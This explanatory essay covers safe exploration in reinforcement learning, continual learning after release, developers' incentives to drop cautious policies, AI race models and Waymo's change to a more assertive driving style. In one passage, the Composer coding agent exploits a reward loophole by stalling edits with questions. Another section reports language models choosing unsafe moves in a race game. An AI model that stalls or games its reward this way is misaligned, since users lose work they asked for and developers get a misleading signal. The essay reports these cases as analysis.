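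An agent that has to explore early does not have to explore forever. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an action that gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent begins with a 25% belief that this time has already come and a 50% belief that it never will. Each later reward counts 10% less than the one before it. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the certain one, so the agent should try it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops, which the endlessly exploring agents in their theorem could not do.

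### Designs that explore in use and keep some separation

Customers might accept a robot that spent its first few days inspecting alleys if it then worked better for years. Norman and Clune built an agent that follows this pattern in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2024). It is meant for settings where the agent gets several attempts in an unfamiliar environment and remembers the earlier ones.

Norman and Clune train two policies. The exploit policy learns to earn as much reward as possible in its next attempt, given a record of earlier attempts. The explore policy learns to make attempts that help the exploit policy do better afterwards, and the reward it earns itself does not count during training. After training, they measure how many exploring attempts give the highest total reward. The finished agent explores for that number of attempts in each new environment and exploits for the rest.

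They separated the two because a single policy that trains for total reward may learn never to explore. Early in training, it can't yet make good use of what it finds, so exploring lowers its reward and training discourages it before it becomes useful. In one test, the agent chose 100 times among options, one of which always gave a reward of 0.5 while the others averaged zero. Four out of five training runs of RL², a standard single-policy method, settled on the guaranteed option and scored exactly 50. First-Explore averaged 127.7, and Thompson sampling, an established algorithm for this kind of problem, averaged 123.3. In a simulated maze where some of the rewards were traps, First-Explore averaged 0.47, and the best possible score was at most 0.64. Two of the three other methods learned to spin on the spot. Norman and Clune picked tasks in which exploring lowers reward at first. When they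 changed two of the tasks to remove this penalty, the single-policy methods did much better.

First-Explore does not guarantee safety. Its explore policy is not trained to avoid losses while exploring, so penalising a dangerous action has little effect on it. Norman and Clune's example is a chef robot that tries a new recipe in someone's home and endangers people or damages the kitchen. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training, but they did not test one. The method also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it does not account for lasting damage such as a kitchen fire.

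SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues propose, keeps a conservative policy as a safeguard for as long as the agent learns. This policy takes over when the safety budget is at risk. The agent plans optimistically inside a learned model of the world. Any planned route that would trigger the conservative policy ends at that point, and the agent gets credit only for the reward that the conservative policy could be relied on to earn from there. This gives the agent a reason to look for better routes that never trigger it.

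Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected cost stays within the safety budget in every episode. They also prove that the average reward it loses per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero. They tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the conservative policy it started with, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout.

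The proofs require a conservative policy that stays within the budget in every version of the world that fits the agent's initial knowledge. They also assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the effects of actions change smoothly, and that the agent estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A race car may meet these assumptions closely enough. An agent that runs commands on an office computer does not, because one wrong character can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes everything. It may also lack a safe fallback, since stopping halfway through a database change can be worse than finishing it. The guarantee limits expected cost, so a rare disaster can still fit within the budget. The theory also assumes that the agent gets a new starting state after each episode. A general agent learning on the job would have to learn from one continuous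 run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work.

Cohen and colleagues' own design needs no resets. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot by watching. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. They prove that the chance of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

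An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves.

Mentee's theorem covers very general environments, but nobody can run the ideal agent it describes, which has to weigh every environment that a computer could simulate. The possibilities Mentee considers from the start must also include the mentor's way of acting, and the mentor must be trustworthy. Even then, Cohen and colleagues say, only the exploration is safe, and a mistaken belief can still lead Mentee to disaster. Supervision would also be expensive. At a 7% rate, a person would have to take over for about 70 steps of a 1,000-step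 job, so a developer who wants to cut costs has an obvious reason to lower the rate.

### Learning after release

Exploration is easiest to confine to training when learning stops at release. Most language models still stop learning then, in the sense that nobody changes their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns new tasks gets worse at old ones.

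But an agent can learn without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish learning within a session, through notes kept between sessions, and through changes to the weights. Many products already let a model keep notes. If a delivery robot records on Monday that an alley is a dead end and reads the note on Tuesday, its two deliveries in effect become one longer episode. Exploring on one job can then help on the next, even though the weights are frozen.

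Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should keep learning in the full sense. They think freezing the policy wastes performance when the world is too complicated for training to cover and a reward signal is still available after release. The world also keeps changing, partly because of what the agent does. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for checkers, which researchers have solved completely.

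Their example from the ride-hailing company Lyft fits the arithmetic above. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and updates its estimates from the results. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, and one bad match usually delays somebody by a few minutes, so T is enormous and L is small. Even so, Lyft's engineers ran extensive experiments before the worldwide launch, and wrote that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

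Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, does not separate exploration from deployment in its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a model, collects users' reactions, updates the weights and releases the new version, repeating the cycle about every two hours. The training method needs data from the model currently in use, so each suggestion shown to a customer also serves as a trial. According to Behdin and colleagues, Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted 28% more of the ones they saw. Those figures do not show how much of the benefit came from constant updating and how much a developer could get by training once on real users' reactions and then freezing the model.

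Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a comparison on live users, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

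At one point Composer became too cautious. It received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The share of sessions with edits dropped, and Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a loophole in the reward, and still want Composer to ask when a request is unclear. But a developer who watches the same measure could also train away justified caution, because they would see a drop in edits within hours but would never see the damage that the skipped edits would have done.

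Researchers are working on similar loops for agents in general. *CLaaS* (2026) loads updated weights directly into the model serving users. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) proposes updating a personal assistant from the day's work while its user is away. Such updates may not always improve the product. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested updates to driving planners, the part of self-driving software that chooses a path, by comparing the planned paths with recorded driving and by letting each planner control a simulated car. None of the 24 updated planners improved on the original in both tests, and none was clearly better at controlling the car. A developer loses little by leaving the released policy unchanged when an update is as likely to do harm as good.

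A developer can keep a form of the split while the system continues to learn by separating candidate versions from the released one. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), an optimiser searches for improvements to the software around a model, including its stored experience, without touching the deployed version. A change goes live only if it helps with the current task, preserves earlier abilities and leaves the system usable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends updating robots offline and checking their performance and compliance with safety limits before redeploying them.

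How well this works depends on the tests and on how often the developer runs them. A company that releases an update every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If each update had a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a dangerous change that the tests missed, the company would have about an 83% chance of releasing at least one such update that year. With monthly updates, the chance would be 1.2%. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest a general-purpose system fully after every step of learning, especially when it learns separately from each user. They recommend building systems that can pause their learning or return to an earlier state.

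Continued learning can also make a cautious policy bold without anyone deciding to replace it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights that later updates change, so the model could forget it. It could forget a learned aversion to risk in the same way. If the delivery robot is deployed with a habit of taking the road and then learns from customers' ratings, nearly every rating will favour speed. If the forklift is rarely in the yard, the robot may try the short cut many times without meeting it, learning each time that the yard is safe. The developer can keep a penalty for rare harm in every update, but needs evidence for it from a source other than customers' ratings.

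## Why a developer might deploy the bold policy, alone and against rivals

A developer loses some sales by keeping a penalty for rare harm in its product. It has a commercial reason to drop the penalty if those sales are worth more than the share of the harm it would have to pay for.

### The developer's profit and its share of the harm

Let G now stand for money: the extra profit a developer would make each year by replacing the cautious policy with the bold one. Let q be the chance of a disaster that the switch adds each year, H the total harm the disaster would do, and f the share of that harm the developer expects to pay, through damages, fines and lost business. A developer that cares only about expected profit will switch if

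G > f × q × H.

Take an invented case. The switch would earn $50 million a year and add a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and the developer would pay 10% of that. Its expected cost is

0.1 × 0.001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year,

so it comes out $40 million ahead. The expected harm to everyone together is $100 million a year, and other people bear $90 million of it. Even if the developer's extra profit counts as a gain to society, society loses $50 million a year, unless customers benefit by at least that much beyond what they pay.

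With these figures, society loses from the switch once q is above 0.05%, but the developer still gains as long as q is below 0.5%. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would also stop gaining at 0.05%.

A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so f is low for the largest disasters. If the developer in the example is worth $10 billion, it pays at most 10% of a $100 billion accident and at most 1% of a $1 trillion one. Its expected cost is $10 million either way, so the larger accident deters it no more than the smaller one.

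The profit also arrives long before the harm is likely to. At a 0.1% yearly risk, a developer that switches has a 99% chance of going ten years without the accident while earning $500 million in extra profit. Its managers may then conclude that the cautious policy was never necessary, even though they would still have had a 95% chance of avoiding the accident for ten years if the risk had been five times higher.

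Owners who care about the harm for its own sake, or who dislike risking the firm, will behave as if f were higher. They still face the pressure the inequality describes, but they can resist it at a cost.

### Estimating a risk that testing seldom reveals

The developer can measure G quickly by running a trial on live customers to see whether they prefer the bold policy. Cursor, for example, could detect a change of about 2% in how much of Composer's code stayed in place. The added risk q is much harder to measure, because a test of ordinary size will usually contain no disaster.

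Suppose the developer runs the bold policy 3,000 times and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The developer can be 95% confident only that the policy fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. In general, this 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs without a failure.

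That is a weak assurance for a product that handles a million tasks a year. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, as in the example, a disaster happens about once in a billion tasks. To show by testing alone that the rate is no higher, the developer would need about three billion runs without a disaster, which equals 3,000 years of normal use.

Testers can do better by staging the hazard. If a forklift blocks the delivery robot's yard in one task out of 1,000, they can put a forklift there in all 3,000 tests. If none of the tests ends in an accident, they can bound the rate of forklift accidents at about one in a million tasks. This works only for hazards that somebody has thought of, and only if the staged forklift behaves like a real one.

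So when managers discuss the switch, they have a figure for G from a sales trial but must largely rely on judgement for q. Someone who favours the bold policy can point to 3,000 runs without a failure, which leaves a colleague who objects with no example to cite.

### What caution costs in sales

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with a less aligned system. A development tax is the money, labour and computing that go into alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before release.

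A developer that keeps the split may have to train a second policy, test it, and sell a product with lower average performance. Training and testing take less money and time as the developer reuses its tools. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The work took about nine months the first time, and he thought OpenAI could by then do it in three. But customers notice the lower performance every time they use the product.

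Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it must produce two answers and keep the better one, it costs twice as much to run, and the tax is 100%. He argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who buy a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. For comparison, ORAC's reward was about 7% below the bold policy's in one simulated robot task and 23% below in another, though lost reward is a poor measure of lost sales.

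He offered the 10% figure as a possibility and gave no data on how many customers would leave. His argument also depends on every firm starting with an equally capable model. A firm whose underlying model is 30% better can take a 10% penalty and still lead, since 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17.

Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike added that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which may have mattered more to many users than the content rules.

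Leike also argued that even a firm with no competitors has reason to avoid a heavily taxed method, because a weaker product is worth less to customers and each month of delay loses sales. This supports premise 3 without relying on premise 4. The pressure is weaker when a developer uses the system for its own work. If the computing for automated safety research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%, and there are no customers who could switch to a competitor.

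### Safety work that improves the product

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some safety methods make a system more capable, so developers adopt them for profit. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for alignment, but every leading laboratory adopted it, including some with little interest in safety, because customers found the trained models much more useful.

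Leike's own evidence supports the same conclusion. On requests from OpenAI's customers, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The essay also cites a 2022 finding by Anthropic that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but somewhat reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights.

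These comparisons set a trained model against a raw one that had not been taught to follow instructions. A developer choosing between a bold policy and a cautious one has already done most of that training and is deciding how to finish it. Suppose customers value a raw model at 40, a trained model that refuses some borderline requests at 100, and the same model without those refusals at 105. Alignment work has added 60 in total, but the developer can still gain 5 by removing the refusals. A commenter on the essay similarly doubted that a model would become less capable if its trainers rewarded helpful answers and stopped rewarding harmless ones.

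Later work found a positive tax in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), safety training given to models that had already learned to reason made them safer but lowered their reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on SafeChain, another safety dataset, but lowered accuracy more.

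The finding applies to that order of training, and a different method might avoid the loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if performance stays level or rises. Its method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains on rewards that a program can check. If methods of this kind succeed, G shrinks and the developer has less reason to switch. The loss is harder to avoid when caution means declining profitable risks. The robot that takes the road, for example, is slower because the road is longer, and better training won't change that.

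### How rivals change the calculation

Suppose the developer already earns $150 million a year from customers who would leave for a rival's bold policy. G then rises from $50 million to $200 million, because switching also keeps those customers. Most of that $200 million is profit the rival would otherwise have made, so it gives the developer a reason to switch but adds less than $200 million to society's wealth.

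Holding back can also prevent less harm when a developer has rivals. Some disasters would hurt the developer no matter who caused them, such as an accident that led governments to ban the whole class of product. If 80% of the business it turns away goes to an equally dangerous rival, holding back lowers the yearly risk of such a disaster by 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.1, and the expected saving falls from $10 million to $2 million.

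*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case in a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In standard investment theory, a firm that might make a very expensive mistake should wait. But the paper argues that if a catastrophe would hit every firm, each firm faces the same loss whether it invests or waits, so the loss cancels out of its decision. Some of the loss still counts if one firm's restraint lowers the total risk.

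### A race with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far a race can reduce safety. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

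A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice, follows in five steps.

1. If every team chooses the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.
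2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
3. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting another team win, because the project succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success e more highly. The cut therefore gains it ε × s × e / μ.
4. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.
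5. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ / (e × n). If that comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. When μ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

The result depends heavily on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. μ is large when the performance gap between a cautious and a bold product is small compared with the differences in skill between firms. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) choose full safety once μ reaches 2. So in this model too, premise 4 has force only if premise 1 does, because rivals punish restraint only when it lowers performance enough to change who wins.

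The race is more dangerous when every team knows every team's capability. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The strongest team always wins in that version, but its safety is only its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a close rival cuts nearly all its precautions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. In its model, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms in the model race even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI.

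### Helping the leader or the laggard

If close competition makes firms cut safety, someone who wants a safer race has to consider which firm to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this with a model that varies the price each firm pays for computing. Each firm divides its computing between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster wipes out the prize and harms every firm.

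The number θ describes how steep the tradeoff between performance and safety is. At a fixed amount of safety computing, the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to performance raised to the power −θ. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and then doubles its performance. With θ = 0, its chance stays at 90%. With θ = 1, the odds halve to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and with θ = 2, they fall to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

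Jensen and colleagues then made one firm twice as productive as the other at turning computing into performance, and added a subsidy that halved the price of computing. When the tradeoff was moderately steep, subsidising the leader was the safest choice. A bigger lead reduces the pressure on the leader, so it spends more on safety. Subsidising the laggard narrows the gap, and both firms then spend less on safety to get ahead.

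At the steepest tradeoffs examined, giving no subsidy was safest, and subsidising the leader was better than subsidising the laggard or both. With a gentle tradeoff, the advice can reverse, because both firms are willing to pay for safety and a subsidy to the leader mostly pushes the laggard to cut back on safety. The reversal depends partly on whether the laggard can cause a disaster without winning.

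By contrast, when a very large subsidy makes one firm's computing almost free, its rival drops out of contention and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. But the model treats the prize as fixed, so a firm with no serious rival has nothing more to gain from performance. The developer in the opening example would still earn $50 million by switching, however far ahead it was. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many chosen settings but did not prove them in general.

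### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Participants earned the following points per round.

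| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared them. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

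In each round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting. But in a prisoner's dilemma, both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Here, judged by a single round's payoffs, both do better if they both choose Unsafe, earning 2.0 each instead of the 1.0 each they would earn if both chose Safe.

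The final setback can turn the whole race into a dilemma. Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 each before the setback and 68 × (1 − r) after accounting for it, where r is the maximum risk. They do worse than the Safe pair only when r is above about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always Safe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices made, from round 2 |
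|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

In the 10% group, then, choosing Unsafe was not a trap, because the pair did slightly better that way. In the other two groups, participants bore the whole loss from their own setback, as if f were 1, and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, although Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that it would. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either.

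The 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others. However, Domingos and Han added that group later, and its mix of nationalities was different. South Africans made up 67 of its 97 participants, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who had last chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, being ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves showed no such drop when ahead. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed.

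Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much Unsafe play the rivalry caused. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe only because it earned more points per round.

The rules also reward very small departures from caution. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and takes the entire prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is only 90% / 9 = 10%. The player expects about 0.9 × 110.4 = 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. A firm in a market like this could win by loosening its cautious policy's risk limit slightly more than its rival did, without replacing the policy.

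### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for human players. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but human players responded mainly to the rival's last move, which had little influence on that model.

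The models' choices are also weak evidence of strategy, because a model can pick a legal move without working out its consequences. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time.

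The game's risk level and the wording of the instructions could both greatly change a model's choices. When given no character to play, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues also told models to play as executives with different attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A firm that asked such a model whether to release a bold policy could get either answer by changing how it described its executives.

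### When restraint can survive among rivals

The race in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* has one winner, and the experiment gives almost all its points to the company in front. But in most software markets, the second firm keeps many of its customers, so losing first place is much better than a disaster. This means a lower e in the paper's model. With three firms and μ = 1, every firm chooses full safety if e is below one third.

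*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize with continuing profits. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

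At a low risk of disaster, racing is the only stable outcome. At an intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold development to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At a high risk, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can sustain restraint without any law or agreement because each has a continuing profit to protect and can see and respond to the other's behaviour.

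Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also show why it is hard to stop firms from racing when the risk of disaster is low. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, but by only 5% if they keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast. Two equal firms then both do better by racing unless the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. They would race even if they trusted each other completely, because they count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

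They found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, which found that information raises the danger. But the teams in that paper's model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Openness is more likely to help when firms can quickly match a rival's move.

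Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of rivalry (roughly premise 4) from the effect of harm that falls on others (roughly premise 3). In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common limit chosen to serve their joint interest.

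Gan then removes the contest for first place and the effect of shared harm in turn. How much of the extra risk each accounts for depends on which is removed first, so Gan averages the results from the two orders. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk. If the chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%, and more than half comes from each laboratory's neglect of the harm it does to the others. Because the two effects reinforce each other, ending the contest alone would remove more of the extra risk than these averages suggest, over 90% in the first case and 69% in the second.

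These percentages follow partly from Gan's assumptions. He set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would choose to put half their computing into research, and he presents the figures as an illustration. The model also concerns the speed of research, so it offers little direct evidence about which finished policy a firm deploys. The result that applies more easily to deployment is that when a single laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry gets much less safety than a common limit would give.

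All these models assume that firms know how safety trades off against performance. Real firms have to estimate this from test records that may not reveal large differences in risk, and the most optimistic firm is the most likely to switch to the bold policy first. Suppose that switching would be a mistake for every firm, and that each has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the danger enough to switch. Among five firms, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The others then face a rival with a bold product. In the experiment, people were most likely to choose Unsafe in that situation.

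Customers who value reliability could push a developer toward the cautious policy, but most of the models leave them out. In Gan's model, laboratories gain nothing from serving customers well. Jensen and colleagues do account for such customers, since θ in their model is small or even negative when the market rewards only safe systems.

How much customers' choices protect against failures depends on who the failures harm and how often they happen. Suppose the bold policy saves a customer $2 on each of 1,000 tasks a year, or $2,000 in total, and each failure costs that customer $5,000. If the policy fails once in 1,000 tasks, the customer loses $5,000 a year on average and has good reason to go back to the cautious product. If it fails once in a million tasks, the average loss is $5 a year, and even a fully informed customer should choose the bold policy.

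Suppose each of those one-in-a-million failures also does $10 million of harm to bystanders. The expected harm is $10,000 per customer each year, five times what the customer saves, but the customer doesn't pay it. Competition for customers therefore does much less to discourage rare failures that hurt other people than frequent failures that hurt the buyer. Those rare failures are among the harms a cautious policy is meant to prevent.

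Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a market that rewards safety, since few people would buy a car they thought dangerous. But they add that a company also decides where its software may drive. Allowing it on city streets as well as motorways makes the product more useful, but also makes the same level of safety more expensive to achieve.

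## Driving software: cautious driving made more assertive

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells cars with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. In 2025, both companies introduced a more assertive driving style. Waymo's change is more informative because its cars had long been known for caution.

These cases only partly match the split between a cautious policy and a bold exploring one, because neither company released a policy that had explored during training. Both changed the behaviour of driving software already on the road, which is more like loosening a cautious policy's limits than replacing it with a bold one. A car can also become more assertive without becoming more dangerous, for example because its software now predicts other drivers better, so a change in driving style does not prove that either company gave up safety for performance.

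### Waymo's change of style

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that San Francisco's Waymos used to drive politely. If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited. One passenger, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, would not take one downtown. She had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

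By the autumn of 2025, people were seeing Waymos drive more assertively. Two changed lanes together in a tunnel where the driver behind had never seen anyone do so. Another pulled away from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it, without waiting its turn, and changed lanes seconds later without signalling. A pedestrian noticed a Waymo accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. In San Bruno, police saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, and an operator apologised through the car's speaker. California police could not yet cite a driverless car, although a new law was about to change that.

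These few sightings show that the cars sometimes drove this way, but not how often. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", where the streets get very busy.

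A simple model shows why busy streets matter so much. Suppose a car always gives way at a junction, and each time it could go, there is a chance p that another car is waiting. On average it lets

p / (1 − p)

cars through before it moves. That is one car when p is 50%, four when p is 80% and 19 when p is 95%. A habit that costs a few seconds in a quiet suburb can hold up a whole street downtown.

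Ludwick would not discuss particular violations. He said the software is designed to respect the rules of the road, but the rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck goes around it, and Waymos now do the same. In a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley added that Waymo had been clear that it was not trying to make its cars break rules.

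The passenger who avoided Waymos downtown now takes them there, and thinks they handle the streets at least as well as an Uber driver. She also said they sometimes startle her by passing so close to other cars.

### Whether hesitation is itself a hazard

A car that stops unexpectedly can cause danger as well as delay, because drivers behind it may swing into the oncoming lane to get past. The overtaking simulations by Li and colleagues suggested that such caution may not even protect the car's own passengers. Ludwick, however, described passive cars only as disruptive and gave no figures for any injuries caused by their hesitation.

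Waymo's safety record is its strongest defence. In December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the company's latest claim of 95% fewer serious crashes alongside its recent failures.

Both figures come from Waymo and compare its cars with human drivers. Judging the change of style would require comparing the assertive Waymo with the polite one on the same streets. If assertive Waymos had five crashes where human drivers had 100, they would be much safer than people, but politer Waymos might have had three crashes, or eight.

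Even with all of Waymo's data, it would be hard to compare the rarest harms under the two driving styles. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, a type of crash that happens once in 100 million miles would happen about once a year. If the new style doubled that rate, one year of data would be only weak evidence of the change, because even at the old rate about a quarter of years would have two or more such crashes.

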